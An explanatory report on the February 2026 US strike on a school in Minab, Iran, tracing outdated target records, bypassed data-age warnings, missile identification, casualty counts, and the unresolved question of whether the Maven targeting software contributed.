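# The Minab School Strike and the Question of AI Targeting

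## The strike and how the question of AI arose

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to take their children home. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. The United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran earlier that morning with air strikes across the country. The United States called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. More than 150 people died at the school, most of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, puts the toll at 157 or more.

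The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which reports to the country's supreme leader, and its site had once been part of the compound. Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the strike, and Israel denied any part in it. On 7 March, President Donald Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. Two days later he said that he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the result of the military's inquiry.

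By then the press had begun to report that inquiry's early findings. Reuters reported on 5 March that US forces were likely responsible, according to its later article *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). On 11 March The New York Times (2026) described a preliminary finding that the strike was an American targeting mistake. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had drawn up the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

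### How a place becomes a target

The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. For a fixed site such as a naval base, it can start years before any war, with an entry in a database. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, in The Washington Post, reports that each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. Such an entry, called a *target record*, gives a site's location, supposed function and status as a possible target.

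*Target vetting* is the checking that should take place after a target is recorded and before it is attacked. Analysts confirm that the place matches its record, lawyers review whether forces may attack it, and a commander approves the strike. A former senior defense official told the Post that approval usually falls to a three-star commander, but can go higher when a target is sensitive. A separate *no-strike list* names protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack without special review. The target list and the no-strike list both depend on analysts knowing what a building is. If a school is on the target list because analysts recorded it as a naval building, the same error will probably keep it off the no-strike list.

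Software is now used at several points along this chain. A *decision-support system* gives information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. ScheerPost (2026) gives the example of drones that circle an area, search for targets with onboard cameras and dive on what they detect. By these definitions, the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, is a decision-support system. It suggests targets and gives commanders a dashboard to inform their decisions, according to the Post, and people approve the strikes. Palantir builds Maven, which reportedly worked with Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, during the Iran war.

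None of the reporting on Minab describes an autonomous weapon. People drew up the coordinates, and under American procedure people approve the strike. The most prominent argument about military AI that week, though, was about autonomy. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration had declared the company a "supply chain risk" over its restrictions. Robert Wright pointed out in Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* that Anthropic's rule would almost certainly not have protected the school even if the Pentagon had honoured it. Somebody had presumably reviewed and approved the target list, which is enough to put the strike outside the ban.

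### Why people suspected AI

The suspicion that AI was involved grew out of Trump's quarrel with Anthropic. He had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company, but Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the military then used Claude in its attack on Iran. On 1 March, The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence in Timing* (2026) relayed the detail most relevant to Minab, that military headquarters including CENTCOM were using the model for "target identification", among other things.

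It is unclear who first connected this with the school. The earliest dated trace is a blog post, *Did claude mistakenly target a girl's school* (2026), which reproduces a chatbot's answer that, as of 2 March, no verified report supported the idea. The post shows that people were asking the question within days of the strike, though the chatbot's answer is not evidence about Minab. Futurism put the question to the Pentagon before the end of the week.

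Most of those who raised the possibility argued from what the public knew about the campaign as a whole. The Washington Post had reported that Maven, which included Claude, suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Since the school was hit on the first day, Wright reasoned, it was "fairly likely" that Claude had played a role in its selection. That guess is reasonable, but it is based on what the system did in general rather than on what it did with this building. A former senior defense official cautioned the Post against this inference, saying that the United States had been developing Iranian targets for decades and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Both views can be right, since software can retrieve an old entry and rank it, but in that case the mistake was already in the entry when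 the software retrieved it.

The speed of the campaign also led people to ask whether AI was involved. Rudaw, citing the Post, reported that Maven had helped American forces identify 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who has written a book on military lawyers, said in a remark quoted by Fortune on 3 March that the machine was recommending targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". He also told The Times of London that he could not rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school as a school. Airwars found that the early tally of targets was higher than the total for the first six months of the US-led bombing of the Islamic State group. The group told the Associated Press (2026) that AI was "likely feeding" the American target banks.

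The 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many analysts work at once, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building target lists before the war. Missiles hit the school within the first hours, so it was probably on such a list. Speed may still have mattered indirectly. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that, given the pace and scale of the operation, older targets may never have been rechecked.

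By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base. Satellite images that The New York Times reviewed show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. It is hard to believe that anyone who studied a recent picture took this for a naval building, so people wondered whether anyone had looked at one, or whether the military had left the task to a machine. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 8 March suggested that, because AI tools learn from published material, Claude might have classed the school as part of the base it once belonged to, if the military had used it here. This was a guess, and the reporting three days later made it unnecessary. The DIA's own data, as it reached CENTCOM, still labelled the building a military target. The painted walls are good evidence that nobody checked that label against a recent image, or that whoever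 did missed what it showed, but they don't indicate whether a person or a program should have caught the error.

Futurism cited as a precedent a 2024 +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used in Gaza that marked at least 37,000 Palestinians as targets. One Israeli source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The case shows how human review can become a formality. But Lavender picked out individual people, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site of a kind that analysts catalogue years ahead, and a different military carried out the strike.

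This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts, published what it billed as an exclusive on 6 March, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*. The story opened by claiming that Pentagon investigators believed inaccurate information from AI had likely caused the bombing, according to a summary posted by the forum user apolloartemis in *AI System Error Likely Caused U.S. Missile Strike on Iranian Girls' School*. An AI program had supposedly included the school among the targets because it relied on old, archived intelligence. The story named no sources, as a reader complained in the discussion thread *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran*. Five days later, reports by The New York Times and Reuters supported the claim about old intelligence but not the claim about AI, and the officials who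 spoke to the Times leaned against AI as the cause.

Some coverage soon dropped these caveats. By 12 March, a ScheerPost headline stated as fact that AI had put the school on America's "kill list". According to Common Dreams, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the same day to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that AI had become the "prime suspect", but blamed human analysts instead.

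### What the military answered

Officials said almost nothing about the school itself. CENTCOM had declined at the outset to discuss which systems it was using. The Pentagon referred Futurism to CENTCOM, which added no information. Hegseth's office also referred the Post's questions about AI and the school to CENTCOM, which declined to comment because of the pending investigation. Anthropic and Palantir also declined to comment.

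On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, spoke about AI in general, confirming that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This addresses a concern about autonomous weapons, but not what the software had shown the people who made the decisions or how closely they had examined it. A day later General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe and was not responsible for the Iran campaign, told Congress that the system had "a number of safeguards", according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). He would not speculate about what had gone wrong at Minab, saying only that there is usually a chain of errors.

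The most specific answer came from anonymous officials, who told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame. The officials said the error was unlikely to have resulted from new technology and was more probably a common human error of wartime. Their view deserves real weight because they knew something of the inquiry, but it was also early. According to the same article, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached CENTCOM, or whether the DIA had newer information. Until the data's route is known, it is difficult to rule out software as a cause.

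### Three questions, not one

Much of the March coverage treated who fired, why the school was a target, and what software contributed as a single question. Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, asked whether the cause was human error or Anthropic's AI, though both can contribute to the same strike. A person can leave a record out of date, a program can pass it on, and a second person can approve it without checking.

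The evidence on who fired is strong, although the United States has never formally accepted responsibility. By June, Airwars notes, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the IRGC base. The mid-March reports attribute the targeting of the school to old information but differ on the details. One person told the Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it for attack, while another knew only of an arms depot target in the same area.

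The evidence is weakest on the role of software, and "AI was involved" could mean several things. Maven might have proposed the school as a target, or only moved an existing entry up a list. It might have shown an outdated record to staff who assumed the program would have flagged any problem. It might also have played no part in the error. The remedy and the people responsible would be different in each case.

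AI came back into the account in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that these officials cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates the case, since AI was one of several causes they cited and the Pentagon had announced nothing. Officials said that some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

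Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). On 23 October, with the inquiry still unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he personally believed that a human had made the final call. As of November 2026, the Pentagon said that its investigation was continuing, and it had released no findings on the strike or AI's role in it.

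## What hit the school, and who was killed

Foreign investigators had to study the strike from a distance. Foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report in the country, and the French news agency AFP had still not been able to reach the school on 9 March, according to its *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). An internet blackout, noted in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), made it harder to contact witnesses and collect their videos. Most of the early findings came from satellite images, footage that Iranians managed to post, and photographs of missile parts. This material was good enough to establish whose weapons landed in Minab and roughly when, but it was much less useful for counting the dead.

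### Timing the strikes

Satellite images gave the first overview of the damage. On 4 March, NPR (2026) used them to show that the attack had hit more buildings than early reports suggested, including a clinic. Satellites pass over only occasionally, so the images show which roofs were destroyed but not in what order.

Video can fill that gap if researchers know where and when it was filmed. To find the place, they match a wall, a sign or a painted playground in the footage with older photographs, a method called *geolocation*. New Lines Magazine published a researcher's account of doing this with the first videos of the school, which appeared on Telegram channels on the day of the strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and the rescue.

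Researchers can estimate what time a video was filmed from the angle of its shadows if they know the place and date. The online investigative group Bellingcat used this method in *Two Waves of Bombing*, published in late March, to separate two waves of strikes on the area. It concluded that a missile had probably hit the school in the earlier wave.

The British broadcaster Sky News and Forensic Architecture published the most detailed chronology on 16 July. Forensic Architecture is a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that uses architectural methods to investigate violence. Sky had sent its international affairs editor, Dominic Waghorn, to Minab, where he met survivors and bereaved families. The researchers combined the families' and survivors' testimony with timed video, satellite images and a 3D model of the school.

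According to this reconstruction, a teacher saw between 10:00 and 10:15 that Tehran was under attack. American and Israeli strikes had begun across Iran at 9:45. Around 11:00 Pouran Gholipour, who ran the boys' section, announced that the school would close, and the girls' section soon followed. Staff began calling parents, but many lived too far away or met too much traffic to arrive in time.

The first nine missiles landed within roughly 90 seconds, starting at about 11:22. In Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*, Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture said that the first strike hit 130 metres from the school. The fourth hit the school about ten seconds later. Mohammad Taha, a nine-year-old boy, was playing in the yard when he heard the first explosion. He ran to his classroom for safety and was killed.

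Videos from between 12:30 and 1:15 p.m. show families and aid workers digging in the rubble, and they got some children out alive. From about 1:45, Iranian news outlets reported an attack on a girls' school, with five dead and more deaths expected. At about 2:30, more missiles hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were still at the scene.

In March the accepted time of the strike was earlier. Amnesty International recorded that Mohammad Ashouri, the governor of Hormozgan province, told an interviewer the missiles struck at 10:45, an hour into the military operation. Other early estimates fell between 10:23 and 10:45. The later time is more convincing because it rests on footage rather than on one official's recollection. It also fits the fact that seven parents and a school bus driver were among the dead, which makes sense if the school had already begun to send children home.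 The decision to do that came at around 11:00.

### How many missiles hit the school

Witnesses and officials disagree about how many times missiles struck the school building. Two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved parent told Middle East Eye that there were two strikes, some time apart. One medic said that after the first strike the principal moved a group of pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second strike killed most of the group. The parent said that the school had called to tell him his daughter was alive, and that she died before he could get there. Minab's mayor and Iran's education ministry counted three hits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, wrote in March that three missiles had struck the compound in rapid succession.

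Some of these accounts can be reconciled. In an interview archived by Airwars, a girl who survived said she was in class, minutes after her teachers had dismissed everyone, when the first missile shattered the windows. The second came a few seconds later and brought part of the upper floor down onto the lower one. Her account closely matches Forensic Architecture's timing, in which one strike hit the neighbouring compound and another hit the school about ten seconds later. A child inside the school would remember two missiles even if only one had hit the building.

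The story of the prayer room is harder to reconcile with this timing. Staff could not have moved a class and telephoned its parents in ten seconds, or even in the minute or so that the rest of the wave lasted. They were already calling parents about the closure when the missiles arrived, so people may later have confused the timing of the calls and the explosions. A missile may also have hit the building later without being caught on any surviving video. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that American forces had struck the school at least twice (Zhang, 2026, *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran That Killed 123 Children*). More than one missile therefore probably hit the school, but the interval between them is still in doubt.

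That interval matters because many reports have described the Minab attack as a "double tap", which usually means a second attack on the same place after people have gathered to help. Two missiles hitting one building seconds apart would be an ordinary way to make sure it collapsed. The afternoon strikes are closer to the usual meaning, since rescuers were certainly present, but the published evidence shows those missiles landing around the school rather than on it again.

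### Identifying the missile

On Sunday 8 March, Iran's semi-official Mehr news agency released a video of a missile falling on a building in the compound. Bellingcat shared a three-second clip and was the first to work out where the video had been filmed. Its researcher Trevor Ball identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile launched from ships and submarines, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*. Thomas and Sardarizadeh's *US missile hit military base near Iran school, video analysis shows* reports that the BBC's verification team confirmed the video was authentic and, with help from outside experts, also identified the missile as a Tomahawk. Munitions experts told CNN that the missile was consistent with a Tomahawk.

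AI-generated videos of the war were already circulating, so the footage could have been fake. NPR judged it to be real after tracing the camera's position to a housing development under construction across the street and matching details in the video, including the sign at the clinic's entrance, with what it knew of the compound.

The Irish Times' *US Tomahawk hit naval base beside Iranian school, new video shows* (2026) noted that neither the Israeli nor the Iranian military has Tomahawks. The United States is therefore the only country in the war that could have fired the missile in the video. CENTCOM had released film of the US Navy launching Tomahawks on 28 February.

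Much of the coverage overlooked that the video shows a Tomahawk hitting a different building, not the school. In March, The New York Times inferred from the smoke already over the school that a missile had struck it shortly before. Moafi now places the footage in the afternoon wave, about three hours after the school was hit. If she is right, nobody has published an image of the missile that hit the school.

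Photographs of missile parts partly fill this gap. Iran's state broadcaster published pictures of fragments that it said came from the school. The New York Times compared them with parts from earlier Tomahawk attacks, including a Globe Motors component and a circuit board, both photographed in Yemen. The serial numbers also followed the Pentagon's way of labelling parts. Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* repeats the newspaper's caution that nobody could confirm where the pieces had been found. Researchers later linked the debris to a 2014 US Navy order for 231 Tomahawks. The parts are therefore very likely genuine, but somebody could have picked them up elsewhere in the compound or in another town.

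For all practical purposes, it is settled that the United States fired, and the case holds even without the fragments. The school and the base were hit within the same 90 seconds, so whoever was attacking the base almost certainly hit the school as well. The two allies had divided Iran between them, with American forces responsible for the south, and the Pentagon's own map of its first day of strikes marked a point at Minab. Within days, Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, told NPR that the town's location made the United States the more likely attacker. The American inquiry's preliminary finding then supported this conclusion. A US official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school's site.

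### The claims that Iran did it

On 7 March, President Trump blamed Iran for the strike on the grounds that its weapons "have no accuracy whatsoever," as quoted by NPR. Poor accuracy could explain a single stray missile hitting a school, but not the series of hits on separate buildings in the compound next door within a minute and a half. Iran would also have had to bomb its own naval base with great precision during an American air campaign.

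The Mehr video appeared a day after his remark. Lewis told NPR that the missile in it did not match any known Iranian cruise missile. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, ruled out the Soumar, the Iranian missile that some people online had named. Trump also suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks of its own, a claim that fact-checkers at the American broadcaster PBS rated false.

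In July a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about the photographs of Tomahawk fragments and whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. He agreed that it could, but added that the images might be "AI-generated". There is other evidence besides those photographs. Commercial satellites recorded the collapsed building, and several news organisations independently matched videos from the ground with pictures taken before the war. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the military had its own evidence.

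Other false claims appeared online, some within hours. Israeli accounts and Iranian monarchist channels on Telegram blamed a failed Revolutionary Guards missile, and offered as proof a photograph from Zanjan, a city in north-west Iran. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported on viral posts that falsely claimed Iran had admitted firing the missile.

### Counting the dead

Almost every death toll originated with an Iranian official, including the 175 in Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The figures differ enough to be confusing, and some press reports added to the confusion.

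| Source | Total | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | 150 | 120 (66 boys, 54 girls) |
| Iranian authorities, as Thomas and Sardarizadeh reported | 168 | about 110 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | at least 182 | at least 168 |
| Iranian officials, as Reuters reported | 175 | most of the total |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) |
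| UN mission, as Zhang reported | over 160 | 123 |

The prosecutor's figure of 156 dead is the best available. He called it final and gave a full breakdown: 120 children, 26 female teachers, seven parents, the bus driver, a worker from the clinic and an unborn child. *Schools Under Fire* (Da Mata and Samimi, 2026), a commentary in a health and human rights journal, used the same total in May.

The number had gone down since March, which is unusual because the government had good reason to emphasise the deaths. The most likely explanation is that the condition of the bodies made the dead hard to count. On 1 March a provincial judge said that officials had identified 140 of the dead and were still trying to identify another 25, which matches the total of 165 given by state media. Some of those 25 sets of remains may have belonged to people already identified. As late as July, officials announced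 that searchers had found 62 more body fragments at and around the school, and DNA tests matched them to 32 pupils.

The figure of 168 has persisted despite the correction. It became a hashtag, and Iran's football team wore it on pins before the World Cup in June. Its meaning has also varied between reports. The BBC reported that 168 people died, while CNN reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. The BBC's version is far closer to the prosecutor's later count, which lists 48 fewer children than CNN reported.

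Three pupils were missing and presumed dead in addition to the 156. Adding them to the prosecutor's count of 120 children gives the UN mission's 123, although the mission may have arrived at its number differently. *The children of Minab Report* (2026), from Femena, an organisation that supports women human rights defenders, listed the missing in April as Razieh Zamani, Makan Nasiri and Mohammad Taha Jafari. Officials in Hormozgan also named three in September, but only Makan Nasiri, who was seven, was on both lists.

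Anyone checking the Iranian totals has to do it name by name. Airwars spent months going through public sources, recorded the names and ages of the people killed, and counted at least 157. Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, also set out to collect names. Neither group is wholly independent of Iranian sources, because most names first appear in funeral notices and local news reports. But a published list of names is much harder to inflate than a total, and Airwars's count is within a few deaths of the prosecutor's.

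The number of children in the building is less certain. Hengaw put it at around 170 and Iran's education ministry at 264. About seven in ten of the pupils present died if the lower figure is right, and fewer than half if the higher one is.

Most news reports, including many of those above, call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school. Femena says this is a mistake media outlets have made since the day of the attack. Boys had classrooms on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, and by the prosecutor's count more boys died than girls. This may be partly because the upper floor collapsed onto the lower one.

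### What the accuracy of the hits implies

Investigators who studied the damage agree that the missiles hit where they were aimed. Human Rights Watch found small round holes in the roofs of several buildings, which guided weapons leave when they enter from above and explode inside. It concluded that accurate munitions, rather than stray ones, caused the damage. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who map war damage at Oregon State University, told NPR that the centres of the explosions looked "pretty clean". Reuters described a direct hit on the school and damage to at least six other buildings. Da Mata and Samimi reported that 12 structures in the compound were hit.

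The main alternative is that a missile malfunctioned and hit the school by accident. An investigation by CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, left open both this and an intelligence failure. A malfunction is now hard to believe, because the Washington Post reported that the school was on the American target list. A faulty missile would have had to miss its own target and hit another one. If two missiles hit the school, as the UN mission concluded, both would have had to malfunction this way. The mission called the building "the intended point of impact" and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

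Lewis thought from the beginning that the strike was precise and also probably a mistake. It could be both because a Tomahawk flies accurately to whatever location people program into it, even if they are wrong about what is there. The mistake at Minab was therefore in the choice of target, before anyone launched a missile.

The strike on the clinic supports the same explanation. The clinic stood within the base's old perimeter, but NPR found that a wall now separated it, like the school, from the military part. A stray missile would not explain hits on both places. Someone using an old picture of the compound, from before the school's site left military use, could have mistaken both for parts of the base.

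Forensic Architecture also examined whether the school had a hidden military purpose. Its researchers built their 3D model from photographs and videos on the school's website, some only weeks old, which showed book fairs, Mother's Day ceremonies and Iranian new year celebrations. They reproduced every classroom, down to the paint on the staircase, and Moafi said they had found no hidden room. The photographs alone cannot rule one out, because a school would be unlikely to publish pictures of a secret store. But the floor plan accounts for every room, which leaves very little space for a hidden one, and nobody has produced any evidence that the military used the building after it became a school.

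The physical evidence shows much less about what happened on the American side. Moafi argues that US forces had ample opportunity to notice their mistake between the first news reports and the second wave of strikes. That may be too strong. The reports began at about 1:45, about 45 minutes before the second wave, and the afternoon missiles may have had other targets that the military still considered valid. But the official who spoke to the Associated Press said that evidence of a hit on the school's site had reached the military almost at once. If so, the military had reason to suspect a problem even without the Iranian television reports.

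The wreckage cannot show whether software helped choose the target. An analyst might have copied the school's coordinates from an old file, or Maven might have placed them high on a list of suggestions. The missile would have hit the same spot and done the same damage either way. Investigators can use serial numbers to trace the missile to a factory and a Navy contract, but not to find out what the person who approved the target saw on screen. That would take the system's logs and the testimony of the people who used it, and the Pentagon has released neither.

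## Why the school was still listed as a military target

The school's military label was probably accurate when the building was part of a naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the same compound as the IRGC base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation. The New York Times (2026) reports that watchtowers once stood near it. The site later changed, but its entry in the American database was not updated.

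### How the site changed

The school's exact opening date is unclear, but satellite images show roughly when the building was separated from the base. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016, and Reuters found it in an image from mid-2015. The Washington Post's analysis found that separate entrances appeared between then and early 2016. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017, and by 2018 the murals on the outer walls were bright enough to see in satellite images.

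The pictures were therefore ambiguous for a year or two, because a walled-off building with its own gate, right beside a base, could have been offices or housing. From 2018 at the latest, they left much less room for doubt. A satellite image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici that also summarised CNN's investigation. Reuters was more cautious about an image from the same month, mentioning only what appeared to be people.

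An analyst could have identified the school from public web pages, which also showed its ties to the Revolutionary Guard (IRGC). The school's website had photographs of pupils in class, and a local business listing included a picture of the alley outside with a sign reading "Girls School". The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, and it gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit of the Guard's navy. Some of the pupils were children of officers on the base and others came from local families, AP (2026) reported.

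The compound changed again a few years later, when new walls went up around what became a medical clinic. This happened in 2022, according to The Washington Post, while *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) dates the separation to around 2024. Hossein Salami, then the Guard's commander-in-chief, cut the ribbon when the clinic opened in 2025. American missiles hit the clinic as well, so the planners' information seems to have left out two changes to the compound, made several years apart.

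### How a target record goes out of date

The official database behind American target lists is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying Los Angeles Times reporting, says the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency is supposed to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but the change is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. American target data for Syria had old entries too, some of them 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

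The New York Times reported that when the DIA's data on a target is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against pictures from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which examines satellite imagery. Officers at CENTCOM are also responsible for checking what other agencies send them. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for keeping the school's entry current. CENTCOM has many DIA analysts working inside it, but the same person said the number of targets could have overwhelmed them.

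Iran's navy was also a low priority for the people who maintain this data. The DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, according to The New York Times. When Trump made the navy a main target of the war, records that analysts had had little reason to review for years became the basis for air strikes.

A listing in the database does not mean that an attack is imminent. Planners choose entries for a target list, then move some of those to a strike list, which requires a senior officer's approval. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that CENTCOM would have kept a longstanding list in case of conflict with Iran, and that the lesson was to review such lists more closely.

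A correction can be lost anywhere along this route. Analysts may never look at the site again, may not recognise what they see, or may record it where planners don't search. Planners may also work from an old copy after someone has corrected the original. Investigators did not know in March whether the DIA held newer information, and Albergotti's sources left open whether analysts had missed the school or had failed to add it to the database.

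### The analyst's note from 2019

According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The note never reached commanders because the tool was not linked to the official database. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

A US official gave AP much the same account. The official said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that word did not spread widely enough between the military staffs and intelligence agencies, and the people who developed targets did not know. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, and may rely on the same one.

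Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Hegseth in July that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why the Pentagon had ignored them. The reports suggest instead that the concerns never reached anyone who could remove the target. Kaine's question about what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts is more useful. Nobody has said publicly what the normal procedure was. If it was just to enter a note in that tool, the analyst did the job properly and the system was badly designed. If the analyst was also supposed to alert whoever maintained the official entry, somebody skipped a step.

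Officials had other chances to correct the record besides the note. The Decoder reports that they reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and Kaine's letter similarly states that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews are harder to excuse than the lost note. Any reviewer who compared the entry with a picture taken after 2018 should have seen a painted playground. Either the reviewers did not have such a picture, or they were checking something else, such as whether the coordinates still matched a building. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but said that the agency's assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis.

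The no-strike list might also have caught the error. But Wes Bryant, who joined the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 and led its work on assessing civilian harm, said it was well known inside the Pentagon that the list was out of date. He told AP that the centre had been updating the lists until Hegseth cut its size and the work stopped. If the school was missing from the list, the cuts may explain why nobody added it later, but they cannot explain why it was missing in the first place, because the school had been open for years by then.

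If a connected database had carried the 2019 note into the official entry, the note would probably have saved the school but could not have saved the clinic, which was still part of the base that year. To protect both buildings, someone would have had to look at the compound again after 2022, or in the weeks before the war.

### The warnings that commanders bypassed

In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had seen warnings that the intelligence behind some Iranian targets was years out of date and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted by Common Dreams. The warnings were part of the software that officers used to develop targets, and both MIDB and MARS displayed them. Commanders approved the strike lists anyway. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for the sake of "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

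Harici gives the fullest account of how this happened. Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish before the operation began. They started with moving targets that American forces were likely to hit first and places that posed an immediate threat to US troops. They left fixed sites for later, on the assumption that buildings do not move. They did not reach the entry for the IRGC facility beside the school, and its information was more than ten years old.

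This order of work makes sense only if checking the fixed sites can wait. Missiles hit the compound at Minab less than two hours after the war began, so planners evidently made it a priority for the first morning, even though analysts had not thought it important enough to check. Whoever scheduled the strikes does not seem to have taken into account which sites analysts had updated.

The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the information, not a school. If much of the target list was equally old, the same message would have appeared repeatedly, and the Minab entry would not have stood out. That would help explain how an officer could click past the message, but it does little to justify the decision. The commanders had been told that a set of targets needed checking, and they approved it without the check.

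One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened because it was "obviously old info". If the record looked obviously old by then, it would have looked just as old shortly before the strike. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), published by Iranian state television's PressTV and drawing on officials involved in the inquiry, reports that officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible. That is a separate discovery from how the mistake happened, so both times can be right.

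### Whether the accounts fit together

Each of these disclosures came from people who would not give their names, and they describe the building in different ways.

| Source | Failure described | What the military thought was there |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | CENTCOM drew up coordinates from old DIA data | A military target |
| The Washington Post, 11 March | The building was on a target list | A factory, or possibly an arms depot |
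| The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times | A 2019 note never reached the official database | A naval facility |
| AP, July | One analyst's discovery did not spread | Not known to be a school |
| CNN, July | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Part of an IRGC naval base |

The entry was old, a correction went into the wrong system, reviewers left the entry unchanged, and commanders then overrode a warning about its age. These failures are compatible with one another. A US official similarly told CNN's Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

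The basic claim, that the US relied on outdated intelligence, is also the best supported. Reuters (2026) had two sources for it in March, one of whom said that the officials who put together the targeting packages appeared to have used outdated intelligence. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported the same from its own sources. Some of these people may have spoken to several news outlets, so the number of articles may overstate the number of sources. The physical evidence also supports the claim and is independent of all of them.

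The sources may also have had their own interests. Blaming bad DIA data would suit CENTCOM, while blaming commanders for ignoring warnings would suit the people who maintain the databases. Outsiders cannot tell who was protecting whom. The accounts published in July added to those from March without contradicting them, which is some reassurance.

It is less clear what the building was supposed to be. The arms depot is the weakest description, because the person who mentioned a depot did not know whether anyone had confused it with the school. The factory description is stronger because it referred to this building in particular. A naval base can contain a workshop or a plant, so "factory" and "part of a naval base" could both come from the same file, with the first describing the building and the second the site.

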